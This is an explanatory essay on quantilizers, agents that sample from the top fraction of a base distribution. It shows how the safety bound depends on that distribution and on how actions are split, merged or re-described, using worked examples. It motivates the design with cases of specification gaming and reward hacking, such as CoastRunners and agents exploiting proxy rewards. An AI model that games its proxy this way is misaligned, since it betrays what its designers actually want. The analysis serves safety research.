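# How a quantilizer's safety bound depends on the way actions are divided up

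## Quantilizers and the distribution they sample from

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an artificial agent that pursues a goal, but not as hard as it can. It draws an action at random from the best-scoring part, say the top 10%, of a probability distribution over actions, whereas most idealized agents take whichever action scores best. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, proposed the design in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper*, a short announcement of that work, explains the motive, which is that the agents theorists usually study can do harm whenever their goal leaves something out.

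Those agents are expected utility maximizers. A maximizer has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and it picks the action with the highest number on average. Taylor's example is a maximizer whose task is to win money on the stock market. Its utility function counts only money, so it takes the most profitable plan even if that plan crashes the market and is only slightly more profitable than the next best. The utility function its designers wrote is a proxy utility (U for short), a score that stands in for what they want but omits part of it.

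*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several harmless versions of the problem that have already occurred. An agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners maximized its points by driving in a small circle and repeatedly hitting the same boost, without ever finishing the race. Simulated creatures selected for walking speed evolved large legs and fell over.

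A proxy can be a decent guide to ordinary behaviour and still lead a maximizer to a poor choice. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A text generator has three possible outputs, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature, and its scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Over the generator's ordinary output, higher scores tend to go with better text. But a maximizer produces the third output every time, with acceptability 0.4, while the unmodified generator averages about 0.74.

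Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this mechanism extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Strong optimization moves the agent out of the range in which the proxy and the real goal were correlated. Weak optimization may give no warning, since the proxy can look fine until the agent leaves that range. It would therefore help to define exactly what it means to optimize somewhat while staying near what is typical, and Demski and Garrabrant present quantilization as one way to do so.

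### The top fraction, on a list of five actions

A quantilizer needs a proxy utility U, a base distribution γ, and a quantile size q. The base distribution gives every action a probability without using U, and q is the fraction of base probability that the quantilizer keeps. With a smaller q, the quantilizer optimizes U harder.

Suppose the stock-trading agent has five options. The numbers below are invented, and the probability of the worst action is far higher than is realistic, to keep the arithmetic easy. The last three columns give the probability that a quantilizer takes each action at three values of q.

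| Action | γ | U | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on falling prices, then start a rumour that crashes the market | 0.02 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Trade with borrowed money | 0.08 | 9 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Buy shares after research | 0.20 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 0.40 | 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy government bonds | 0.30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With q = 0.2, the quantilizer ranks the actions by U and works down from the top until it has a total base probability of 0.2. The rumour and borrowed-money actions together have a base probability of 0.10. Buying shares after research has a base probability of 0.20, but only 0.10 of that fits, so the quantilizer keeps half of it. It drops all lower-ranked actions and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.2 so that they add up to 1.

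An action a above the cut-off gets probability γ(a)/q, an action below it gets 0, and the action straddling it gets the remaining probability. Carey defines the quantilizer this way and, following Taylor, allows any order among actions with equal scores. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) expresses the cut-off as the lowest score M such that a draw from the base distribution scores above M with probability at most q. In the example, M is 7 because a draw from γ scores above 7 with probability 0.10 and above any lower threshold down to 4 with probability 0.30.

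A programmer can approximate a quantilizer without listing every action. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, a lay introduction to the subject, describes drawing many samples from the base distribution, scoring them, and picking at random among the best. With q = 0.2 and a thousand draws, the agent would choose one of the top two hundred.

At q = 1 the quantilizer discards nothing and samples from the base distribution γ, regardless of the scores. Once q is as small as the base probability of the top action, that action takes up the whole quantile, and shrinking q further changes nothing. The quantilizer is then a maximizer, as in the table's last column, but only over the support of γ, meaning the actions to which γ gives a probability above zero. If there were a sixth option, breaking into the exchange's computers, with a score of 1,000 and a base probability of exactly zero,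 an ordinary maximizer would take it, but a quantilizer would not at any q.

A quantilizer with an intermediate value of q can do better than both plain imitation and the maximizer. With the three-output text generator and q = 0.5, it produces the rare bad output with probability 0.04 and the best one with probability 0.96. Its average acceptability is 0.88, compared with 0.74 for plain imitation and 0.4 for the maximizer. At q = 0.05, the probability of the bad output rises to 0.4 and the average falls to 0.70, below that of imitation.

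Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car between two hills, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. People supplied the demonstrations, and the proxy rewarded something slightly wrong, such as leaning forward instead of hopping forward. The agents that simply maximized the proxy gamed it in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, so the abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is overstated. The quantilizers were also approximations, because they learned from a sample of demonstrations and had no access to the base distribution itself.

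### What the base distribution contributes

In the text generator example, the quantilizer did well at q = 0.5 because the bad output was rare in the base distribution γ. If the base probabilities change to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 while the outputs and scores stay the same, the same quantilizer produces the bad output 60% of the time. Its average acceptability is then 0.60, which is worse than the 0.645 from imitation. All the information about what is safe is in γ and none is in the utility function, since the worry is that the utility function omits something important.

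Taylor suggested that the base distribution γ could, for example, weight each action by how likely a human is to perform it. The agent would then be a compromise between a person and a maximizer, favouring actions that score well under U but staying near the kinds of thing people do. MIRI illustrates this with an AI system whose goal is to reduce cancer. One perverse strategy is to increase the rate of some other fatal illness, so that fewer people live long enough to die of cancer. This strategy might score highly under a badly specified goal, but if people would hardly ever do it, its base probability is tiny and a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it.

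Taylor's answer to an old objection relies on the same reasoning. Quantilization is a way to make precise what economists call satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. Critics point out that a satisficer might build a maximizer and leave the work to it, since that would get good enough results. A quantilizer can avoid this, but only if γ gives a very low probability to handing over control in that way.

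*When to use quantilization*, a forum post by Carey, gives a reason to expect human behaviour to contain the information missing from the stated goal. A teacher may forget to mention some possible failures when writing down the goal, but ought not to leave out mistakes that the teacher also makes often. The demonstrations are therefore supposed to supply what the instructions omit. This reasoning is easy to accept in modest cases, but it relies on an assumption about the demonstrators that people have challenged.

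Demski and Garrabrant explain the logic with a heap of apples. If the heap is large and contains a single rotten apple, a random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody knows which apple is rotten. Suppose the heap has ten thousand apples and the picker chooses at random from the most attractive 1%, which is a hundred apples. The rotten one may well be among them, in which case the chance of picking it rises from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred. In general, a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution γ has an expected harm at most 1/q times that of sampling from γ itself. The bound therefore depends on how harmful γ is, and Demski and Garrabrant go on to ask, "Where do 'trusted' distributions come from?"

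They leave the question open. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, says more bluntly that nobody knows how to write such a distribution down explicitly; the natural alternative is to train a model on what people do. *Quantilization*, a reference page on an AI safety forum, calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design. That is fair to say of the guarantee, which requires someone to know that the samples come from a safe source, but it seems a little strong for the engineering, since drawing samples and keeping the good ones is easy.

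### One email, or every possible email

Outside textbooks, the list of actions is rarely given in advance, although we have treated it that way so far. For a program that handles a company's correspondence, one list of what it can do in the next minute has three entries: send an email, make a phone call, and wait. A much longer list has a separate entry for every possible email, with its exact wording and recipient. Both lists cover the same behaviour. Each is a partition, a division of possible behaviour into non-overlapping units that each count as one action. The longer list is a refinement of the shorter one because it can be made by splitting the entry "send an email".

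A few of those emails would ruin the company, for instance by sending a fraudster the passwords to its payment system. An action's cost, c, is the harm it does that the proxy utility leaves out. It is never negative, and the designers do not know it in advance. The catastrophic event, B, is the set of all behaviours that lead to catastrophe. In this example, B contains the same ruinous emails whichever list the designers use. The short list has no separate entry for them, so they are a small part of "send an email", an entry that is mostly harmless.

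Safety depends on γ(B), the base mass of B, which is the total probability that the base distribution gives to the catastrophic event B. Suppose clerks in this job send an email in 60% of minutes, and one email in a million is ruinous. Then γ(B) is 0.6 × 0.000001, or six in ten million. If a designer splits "send an email" into individual messages and weights each message by how often clerks write it, the probabilities of the ruinous messages still add up to six in ten million.

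A second designer has no records of what clerks write, so she lists 10,000 possible actions, most of them emails, and gives each the same weight. Thirty of them are ruinous, so her γ(B) is 0.003, which is 5,000 times the first designer's. The program, the proxy utility and the company are the same as before. Both designers have applied the definition of a quantilizer correctly, but with q = 0.1, the guarantee limits the probability of catastrophe to at most six in a million for the first designer and 3% for the second.

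Since the bound is relative to γ, anyone who relies on it has to know what determines γ, and whether γ(B) changes when someone changes the list of actions. A reader of *explained simply quantilizers* raised this problem with an example from parenting. His children earn points for trying new foods, and the family argues about how much an old food must change to count as new. He asked whether a superintelligence could generate thousands of trivial variations on one effective and dangerous action, and none on any other. If every variation counted as an entry of equal weight, the dangerous action would fill the top of the list.

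The reply he got was that a quantilizer is meant to sample from a learned approximation of what humans, or some other trusted source, would do, not from a list like his. A thousand variants that people would hardly ever produce then add very little probability. This is a good answer to the trick with the list, but it assumes that the frequency of human actions doesn't depend on how one sorts the actions into kinds or which humans one counts, and that the learned model estimates it correctly.

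## Calculating the cost bound from the probability of catastrophic actions

How much a wrong assumption about the base distribution γ matters depends on how the guarantee uses γ. The guarantee relies on the fact that any action is at most 1/q times as likely under a quantilizer as under γ. The ratio of an action's probability under the agent to its probability under γ is called its density ratio.

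### From single actions to catastrophe

The probability Q(a) that a quantilizer takes action a is at most γ(a)/q. It is exactly γ(a)/q for actions above the cut-off and 0 for actions below it. For the action at the cut-off, the quantilizer keeps the part of the base probability that still fits in the quantile, which is at most γ(a), and divides it by q. So Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for this action too, as Carey also proves. In the stock-trading example with q = 0.2, buying shares after research has a limit of 0.20/0.2 = 1 and an actual probability of 0.50.

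Now multiply both sides by the action's cost, c(a). Cost is never negative, so the inequality still holds, and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c] / q

where E_Q[c] is the average cost of the quantilizer's choices and E_γ[c] is the average cost of choices drawn from γ. This is Taylor's theorem. MIRI gives two cases of it: sampling from the top 10% costs at most 10 times as much on average as sampling from γ, and sampling from the top 1% costs at most 100 times as much. The proof does not use any information about which actions are costly or how they rank under the proxy utility U.

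The same inequality limits the probability of catastrophe. Let every behaviour in the catastrophic event B cost 1 and everything else cost 0. The average cost is then just the probability of B, so

P(B) ≤ min(1, γ(B)/q)

where P(B) is the probability that the quantilizer produces a catastrophe. The minimum is there because γ(B)/q can exceed 1 and a probability cannot. If an action leads to catastrophe only some of the time, c(a) can be the chance that it does, and the same argument works.

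The quantilizer reaches this limit when all of B ranks inside the top fraction q. In the stock-trading example, B is the top-scoring rumour, and its probabilities of 0.04 at q = 0.5 and 0.10 at q = 0.2 are the maximum the formula allows. If buying government bonds were the catastrophe instead, the formula would allow a probability of 0.6 at q = 0.5, but the true probability would be zero because bonds have the lowest score. A designer shouldn't assume that catastrophic actions will score this low.

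When γ(B) is at least q, the formula gives an upper bound of 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The actual probability of catastrophe may also be 1. This happens when B fills the whole top quantile, so that every draw is catastrophic, as with the rumour at q = 0.02.

### Working the numbers

If the base mass of B is one in a million (10⁻⁶) and q is 0.01, the probability of catastrophe in one decision is at most 10⁻⁶/0.01 = 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand. The table gives the bound for other values.

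| Base mass γ(B) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10⁻² | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

All of these limits are for a single draw. An agent that makes many decisions needs a separate calculation.

A designer chooses q, but γ(B) has to be estimated, and estimates of very rare events are often poor. Suppose the designer knows only that γ(B) lies between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴. With q = 0.001, the limit on P(B) is between 10⁻⁵ and 0.1. The lower limit might be acceptable for a system that makes one important decision, but the upper one would allow up to a 10% chance of disaster. Any error in the estimate changes the limit by the same factor, so if γ(B) is really a thousand times the estimate, the true limit is a thousand times the calculated one, up to a maximum of 1.

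The same uncertainty restricts how hard the agent can optimize. To keep P(B) below some tolerance, q must be at least γ(B) divided by that tolerance. With a tolerance of one in a thousand, a base mass of 10⁻⁸ would permit q = 0.00001, and a base mass of 10⁻⁴ would require q = 0.1. A designer who can't rule out the higher base mass has to use the larger q, and gives up most of the optimization that the lower one would have allowed. With a base mass of 0.01, no value of q meets the tolerance, since even pure imitation (q = 1) gives P(B) = 0.01, which is ten times the tolerance.

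The second designer in the email example had this problem. Her base mass is 0.003, so her limit can't go below 0.003 at any q. Changing q therefore can't always make up for a poor choice of partition and weights.

The limit on expected cost has the same weakness, perhaps in a worse form. Suppose that ordinary mistakes contribute 2 units to the average cost under γ, and that a catastrophe costs a billion units and has a base mass of 10⁻⁶. The catastrophe then contributes 1,000 units, which is almost all of E_γ[c]. But a year of records might not contain a catastrophe, in which case the average cost in those records could be about 2.

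### Nothing with the same guarantee scores higher

Many other rules would also keep the expected cost to at most 1/q times that of γ. Taylor proved that none of them achieves higher expected proxy utility than the quantilizer.

An agent that keeps to this limit for every cost function can't take any action a with probability above γ(a)/q, because it would exceed the limit if only that action had a cost. For example, suppose an agent is claimed to stay within a factor of 5 but trades with borrowed money 60% of the time, an action with probability 0.08 under γ. If this is the only harmful action and it costs 100, the average cost is 8 under γ and 60 under the agent, which is 7.5 times as much.

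The probability of each action a is therefore at most γ(a)/q. By definition, a quantilizer gives the best-scoring action its maximum probability, then does the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This produces the highest average score possible under these limits.

The theorem shows only that the quantilizer is optimal for a designer who knows nothing about the cost except its average under γ. In the stock-trading example, an agent that always buys shares after research has a density ratio of 1/0.20 = 5 on that action and 0 on the others, so it has the same guarantee as the quantilizer with q = 0.2. This simple agent scores 7, while the quantilizer averages 12.1. But the quantilizer starts the rumour 10% of the time, and the simple agent never does. Anyone who knew that the rumour was the dangerous action would prefer the simple agent.

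### The adversary who chooses the cost

Taylor's result can also be read as a game. The agent first chooses its probabilities, and an adversary then chooses a cost function, which must be non-negative and average at most k under γ. The adversary does best by putting all the cost on the action with the highest density ratio, because each unit of average cost under γ raises the agent's expected cost the most there. Against a quantilizer, this makes the expected cost k/q, so the agent is guaranteed at least its expected proxy utility minus k/q.

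The designer can use this to choose q if they can quantify k in the same units as U. The table shows the guaranteed result for the stock-trading example.

| q | Average U | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.32 | 4.82 | 4.32 | 3.32 |
| 0.7 | 6.74 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 3.89 |
| 0.1 | 17.2 | 12.2 | 7.2 | −2.8 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 25 | 0 | −50 |

At k = 0.5, the agent should start the rumour every time, because an action with a base probability of 0.02 can't have a cost above 25 without pushing the average cost above 0.5. At k = 1, the best quantile size is 0.1. At k = 2, it is 0.7, which is close to imitation. A fourfold increase in k therefore changes the recommended behaviour from reckless to timid. The example is artificial, but I see no reason to expect real cases to be much less sensitive to k.

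In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give a reason to assume an adversary even when nobody is actually placing the costs. In their slightly different setting, an agent reads its reward from a signal that is wrong in some states of the world. It explores all the states, then picks one at random from those where the observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. Randomizing would achieve nothing if the wrong readings were scattered at random, but in the cases that worry people, they occur in exactly the states the agent prefers. Everitt and colleagues compare this with the sorting algorithm Quicksort, which is fast on average but slow on certain inputs. Programmers often shuffle the input first, so that no particular input is reliably slow.

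Their guarantee has a similar form to Taylor's. The chance of ending up in a corrupt state is at most the number of corrupt states divided by the number of states above the threshold, so the bound is uninformative once there are as many corrupt states as states above the threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and enough states score highly, a well-chosen threshold keeps the average loss to about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the same conditions, agents without this protection can have a loss close to 1.

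### Rules that settle on one action

The cost bound for always buying shares after research is usable because γ gives that action a probability of 0.20. In general, an agent that always takes the same action a has a density ratio of 1/γ(a) on that action, which can be very large. If a program always sends one exact email that clerks would write with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, its expected cost could be 10⁴⁰ times the clerks'. If the action is a continuous quantity, such as the angle of a steering wheel, each exact value typically has probability zero, so there is no finite bound.

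Carey points out that this applies to some methods that look cautious. A designer might score each action by a weighted sum of its proxy utility and its resemblance to human demonstrations, and have the agent take the action with the highest score. Even if that action looks ordinary, the agent puts all its probability on it, and an adversary could assign all the cost to that one action with almost no effect on the average cost under γ.

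A quantilizer also sends one exact email, but it draws that email at random from a large set, so an adversary who has to place the harm beforehand can't know which wording to choose. Often, harm doesn't depend on exact wording, and a message very similar to thousands of harmless ones is harmless too. This may be why such methods can work in practice, but it is additional knowledge about the cost, which the proof doesn't assume.

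*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) studies reward hacking, in which an agent exploits errors in its proxy. It replaces the limit on average cost with the assumption that the proxy and the true reward are correlated over the behaviour of a base policy, which plays the role of γ. In its traffic simulation, the policy that exploits the proxy leaves cars standing indefinitely on on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) keeps this assumption and trains an agent against the worst true reward that satisfies it. The resulting penalty depends on the chi-squared divergence, the average under γ of (density ratio − 1)², whereas a quantilizer limits the largest ratio.

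For rare catastrophes this makes a large difference. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 and a clean cut-off has a chi-squared divergence of 99. If γ(B) = 10⁻⁶, its probability of catastrophe is at most 10⁻⁴. Another agent with the same divergence could produce a catastrophe about 1% of the time, because a very high ratio on a very rare event adds little to the average. Liu and colleagues also fix the standard deviation of the true reward under γ. This means an event with base probability 10⁻⁶ can be at most about 1,000 standard deviations below the mean, but it does not make the event less likely.

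Both papers prove their lower bounds only for policies that take only actions the base policy sometimes takes. A quantilizer automatically meets this condition. For policies that don't, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily low.

### When the proxy also leaves out benefits

So far, the proxy utility has omitted only harms, but in what Carey calls the robust reward problem, it can also omit benefits. An action's true value is U plus an implicit reward I, which can be positive or negative and which the agent doesn't know. The agent can assume only that I averages at least −k over the human demonstrations, whose distribution serves as γ. The aim is to find the strategy with the highest guaranteed value across every I that meets this condition. The answer depends on whether I has an upper limit, a lower limit, or neither.

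Suppose first that an action's hidden benefit, I, is never more than C. Then C − I is never negative, so it can serve as the cost in Taylor's theorem. The quantilizer's hidden benefit therefore averages at least −k/q − C(1 − q)/q. Carey shows that quantilization still has the best guarantee, but the extra term, C(1 − q)/q, can be large.

For example, suppose 99% of what clerks do has a hidden benefit of 10, and the other 1% has a hidden cost of 1,000. The average is −0.1, which looks almost harmless. If U ranks the bad 1% at the top, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does nothing else and loses 1,000 every time. The formula gives the same result: −0.1/0.01 − 10 × 0.99/0.01 = −1,000. The original theorem still holds, since the harms alone average 10 under γ and have risen a hundredfold. But a designer who looked only at the net average would miss these harms. MIRI mentions a related warning from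 Taylor that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility.

If hidden benefits have no upper limit but hidden losses never exceed L, a quantilizer loses its advantage. It drops some actions entirely, and all the hidden benefits could be in those, with a loss of L on each action it keeps. It can then be sure only of its average U minus L. A maximizer also risks L, and has a higher U. Imitation can be sure of the average U under γ minus k. The best guarantee therefore comes from maximizing or imitating, depending on the numbers. (Carey's theorem as printed states that no strategy can beat either of the two guarantees, which can't be right, because each of them sometimes beats the other. His proof supports the weaker claim that nothing beats the better one.)

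If hidden costs and benefits can be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of γ has any guarantee. Any other strategy takes at least one action more often than γ does and at least one less often. An adversary can give the first action a hidden cost and the second a hidden benefit that cancel under γ. In the stock-trading example, suppose the index fund has a hidden benefit of 2,500 and the rumour a hidden cost of 50,000. Under γ these contribute 0.40 × 2,500 − 0.02 × 50,000 = 0. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 never buys the index fund and starts the rumour 10% of the time, so it loses 5,000 on average. Doubling the hidden benefit and cost doubles this loss, so it has no upper bound.

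A strategy without a guarantee may still do well. Carey's quantilizers did best in the hopping task, where hidden value has no upper or lower limit. But for an agent that acts freely in the world, it is hard to defend a firm upper limit on the good people do that the goal leaves out.

The limit on the probability of catastrophe still holds, because it counts each catastrophe as 1 and everything else as 0, which leaves hidden benefits out of the calculation. Even with no guarantee about how useful the agent will be overall, a designer can therefore know that P(B) is at most γ(B)/q, provided the figure for γ(B) is right.

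## Splitting, merging and re-describing actions

The correspondence program's short list has a single entry for "send an email", while the long list has an entry for each individual message. Whether the guarantee survives a move between them depends on how the designer makes it. If she splits an entry and shares its probability among the parts, γ(B) and the bound don't change. If she merges actions that have different proxy scores, the bound stays the same but the quantilizer may choose differently. If the agent picks "send an email" and then searches for the best possible email, the bound fails, even though every number on the short list is correct.

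### Sharing an action's probability among its parts

Call the entries on the short list coarse actions and those on the long list fine actions. A map g sends every fine action to the coarse action that contains it. For instance, g sends "email a customer to ask for an order number" to "send an email". The two lists agree if each coarse action A has the total probability of its parts:

γ(A) = the sum of γ(a) over all fine actions a with g(a) = A

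A re-description is consistent if it changes the partition or labels but leaves the probability of every event unchanged. The second designer's re-description in the email example was not consistent, because she weighted all her entries equally and so replaced γ with another distribution.

A consistent re-description cannot change γ(B). On the long list, γ(B) is the sum of the probabilities of all the ruinous fine actions. The short list doesn't show those actions separately, so let β(A) be the fraction of coarse action A's base probability that leads to catastrophe. Then γ(A) × β(A) is the total probability of the ruinous parts of A, and summing this over all the coarse actions gives the same γ(B). This is why splitting "send an email" left the base mass at six in ten million, and the same holds if the parts are different wordings of one message.

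The bound on the probability of catastrophe is γ(B)/q, so it doesn't change either. The bound on expected cost also stays the same, as long as the cost of a coarse action is the average cost of its parts, weighted by their base probabilities.

The same is true of continuous actions. If a designer measures the angle of a steering wheel in radians instead of degrees, the probability density at every angle becomes about 57 times as large, because a radian is about 57 degrees. But the agent's density and the base density both grow by this factor, so their ratio stays the same, and so does the probability of turning the wheel far enough to leave the road.

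A quantilizer that works from the short list chooses coarse actions, but the company cares about the emails that go out. The probability of catastrophe is the sum of Q(A) × β(A) over the coarse actions. Since Q(A) is at most γ(A)/q, this sum is at most γ(B)/q, as before. But β(A) describes emails drawn from γ, so the calculation assumes that once the quantilizer has chosen "send an email", the message comes from γ's distribution over emails.

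Going from the long list to the short one requires no such assumption. If every fine action has a density ratio of at most 1/q, then so does every coarse action, as adding up its parts shows. The limit carries over from coarse actions to fine ones only if the details are drawn from γ.

A program that draws complete emails from γ, scores them and keeps the best ones meets this condition automatically. Other designs can violate it even if they don't optimize anything. Suppose half of the clerks' emails go outside the company and 1% contain a password, but only one in a million does both, because clerks send passwords almost exclusively to colleagues. A program that draws the recipient and the text separately, each from the clerks' own distribution, sends a password outside the company in 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5% of its emails. That is 5,000 times the clerks' rate, even though the recipients and the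 texts each have the right frequencies on their own. To split emails into parts consistently, the program would have to draw the text from the distribution of texts that clerks send to the chosen recipient.

The hopping robot in Carey's experiments had a related problem. The demonstrations contained three possible movements for each joint, coded as −1, 0 and 1, and a separate network for each of the three joints learned to predict them. When the robot ran, the program used the average of the predicted movements instead of sampling one. If the demonstrators pushed a joint forward half the time and back half the time, the average is to leave it still, which they may never have done in that position. An average of 0.3 isn't one of the demonstrated movements. So even with perfect predictions, the limit of 1/q on the density ratio would not have applied to these agents. Their good results at hopping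 are evidence that imitating the better demonstrations helps, but they are little evidence about the bound.

### When split actions tie at the cut-off

A consistent re-description preserves the bound. The quantilizer also behaves the same way, apart from ties, if all the parts of each coarse action have the same proxy utility. A draw from γ then has the same chance of scoring above any given level on both lists, so the cut-off M is the same. Each part a of a coarse action A above the cut-off gets probability γ(a)/q, and these probabilities add up to γ(A)/q, the probability A has on the coarse list. Parts of an action below the cut-off get probability zero.

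The difficulty arises at the cut-off, where splitting one action produces several with equal scores. In the stock-trading example with q = 0.2, the quantilizer had room for only half of "buy shares after research", which has a base probability of 0.20. Suppose the designer splits this action into buying shares in banks, mines, shops and software firms, each with a base probability of 0.05 and a score of 7. The quantilizer has room for only 0.10 of the four actions' combined base probability.

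Taylor and Carey allow any order among actions with equal scores, so two programmers who order the same actions differently can get different agents. If one programmer puts banks and mines at the top of the list, for example, the quantilizer buys each of them with probability 0.25 and never buys the other two.

The definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* removes this freedom. It divides whatever room is left at the cut-off in proportion to base probability, and treats all other actions as before. Write γ(U > M) for the total base probability of actions scoring above M, and γ(U = M) for that of actions scoring exactly M. Then an action that scores exactly M gets

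Q(a) = (γ(a)/q) × (q − γ(U > M)) / γ(U = M)

Each of the four kinds of share gets (0.05/0.2) × (0.2 − 0.1)/0.20 = 0.125, for a total of 0.5, the same as the unsplit action. Every tied action receives the same fraction of γ(a)/q, so how finely a designer splits them doesn't matter, and the quantilizer's choices now match exactly on the two lists.

Both rules keep the guarantee. If buying mining shares were the harmful action, its limit would be 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, and its actual probability would be 0 or 0.25 under the arbitrary order and 0.125 under the proportional rule. The arbitrary order is easier to implement incorrectly, though. Carey's formula gives all the leftover probability to one action at the cut-off, but does not specify which one when several actions tie. His proof of the limit assumes it is the action at which the running total of base probability reaches q. If a programmer gave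 all the leftover to the first tied action instead, the quantilizer would buy bank shares with probability 0.5, twice the limit. This might never come up with only a few distinct actions, but splitting actions creates many ties.

### Softmax is stable too, but has no fixed limit

Some agents other than quantilizers also behave the same after a consistent split. A softmax agent, also called Boltzmann-rational, makes high-scoring actions more likely without excluding the others. In the usual version, which *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* also uses, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(U(a)/T), where a lower temperature T means harder optimization. This version has no base distribution, so its behaviour depends heavily on how the actions are listed. If the only options are an index fund and a bond with the same score, the agent chooses each half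 the time. If the index fund is listed as three identical funds, the agent buys an index fund three quarters of the time.

Weighting by the base distribution γ solves this by making an action's probability proportional to γ(a) × exp(U(a)/T). If a designer splits an action into parts with the same score as the original, the parts have the same exponential factor and their base probabilities add up to the original one, so the total doesn't change. This method also has no cut-off, so there are no ties to settle.

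This agent's density ratio has no limit that holds regardless of the scores. In the stock-trading example with T = 10, the agent starts the market-crashing rumour with probability 0.66, which is 33 times the base probability of 0.02. If the rumour's proxy utility were 100 instead of 50, the probability would be above 0.99. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 starts the rumour 10% of the time in both cases, because the scores affect it only through their ranking. This difference is important when the proxy utility may be wildly wrong about a few actions.

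Stability under splitting is useful in a decision rule, but it does not provide a safety bound. A designer who knows the range of the scores can restore a limit, because the density ratio of this softmax agent is at most exp(R/T), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest scores and T is the temperature. The scores in the example run from 2 to 50, so a temperature of 30 keeps the ratio just under 5, which is the quantilizer's limit when q = 0.2. But the designer must be sure that no action can score above 50.

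### Merging actions with different scores

Suppose the correspondence program has to deal with a complaint, and its list contains four actions: delete the customer's records (base probability 0.01), give a refund (0.09), write an explanation (0.10) or leave the complaint open (0.80). Deleting the records makes the complaint disappear but is catastrophic for the company, and its base probability is again unrealistically high. The quantile size is 0.1, so the probability of deletion can be at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1.

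A designer might merge the deletion and the refund into a single action, "change the customer's account", with a base probability of 0.10. Choosing it leads to a deletion one time in ten and a refund nine times in ten, so its score is the average of the two original scores, weighted by base probability. Actions with uncertain results are ordinarily scored this way. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* treats every option as a lottery over outcomes and ranks them by expected utility.

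The table gives the quantilizer's choices for two different proxy utilities, with the four actions listed separately and with the first two merged.

| Action | γ | U counts complaints removed | Separate | Merged | U penalizes deletion | Separate | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the records | 0.01 | 100 | 0.10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Give a refund | 0.09 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
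| Write an explanation | 0.10 | 20 | 0.90 | 1 | 15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Leave it open | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the proxy counts the number of complaints removed, deletion has by far the highest score. If deletion is a separate action, the quantilizer takes it with probability 0.1, the most the bound permits. The merged action scores only (0.01 × 100 + 0.09 × 10)/0.10 = 19, just below the explanation's 20. The explanation has a base probability of 0.10 and fills the whole quantile, so merging reduces the probability of deletion to 0.

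With the proxy that penalizes deletion, merging has the opposite effect. When the actions are separate, the quantilizer gives a refund or an explanation and never deletes anything. The merged action scores (0.01 × 5 + 0.09 × 30)/0.10 = 27.5, easily the highest, so it fills the quantile. It is a deletion one time in ten, which raises the probability of catastrophe from 0 to 0.1.

The bound is 0.1 throughout, and all four agents stay within it. Merging helps here when the proxy badly overrates the catastrophic action, because averaging lowers the inflated score. If the proxy correctly ranks the catastrophe low, merging does harm, because the catastrophe then shares in the refund's good score. A designer who distrusts the proxy might therefore favour coarse actions, but whether they help depends on how the proxy goes wrong. If the explanation had scored 18 instead of 20 under the first proxy,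 the merged action would have ranked first and the probability of deletion would have stayed at 0.1.

Merging actions never raises the average proxy utility. Under the first proxy the average falls from 28 to 20, and under the second from 28.5 to 27.5. The quantilizer with merged actions still gives each original action a probability of at most γ(a)/q, and Taylor proved that no agent within those limits achieves a higher average than the quantilizer that ranks the original actions separately. Merging therefore weakens optimization without changing q. If the designer merged all four actions into one, the program would imitate the clerks at any quantile size and delete the records 1% of the time.

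This can happen without anyone merging actions on purpose. If the software that computes U detects only that the program changed the customer's account, it gives deletions and refunds the same score. The quantilizer then in effect treats them as one action, even if it samples from a list that names them separately. Suppose engineers later improve the software so that it predicts the result of each action correctly. Under the proxy that counts how many complaints are removed, the improved program starts deleting records 10% of the time, although γ, q and the stated goal haven't changed. The safety bound holds with either evaluator, but a good record with a crude evaluator is weak evidence about how the system will behave with a better one.

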